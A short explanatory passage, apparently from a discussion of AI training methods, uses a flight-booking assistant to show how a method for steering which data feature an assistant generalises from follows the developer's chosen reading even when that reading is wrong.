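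The method also favours whichever reading the developer chooses, even if it is wrong. Suppose every booking in a training set is both cheap and early, and the developer adds the instruction "always choose a flight that lands before the meeting" because they regard early arrival as an accident of the data. If the method works, the assistant will learn to look for low fares and ignore arrival times. This suits users who join meetings by telephone but may cause those attending in person to miss the start.
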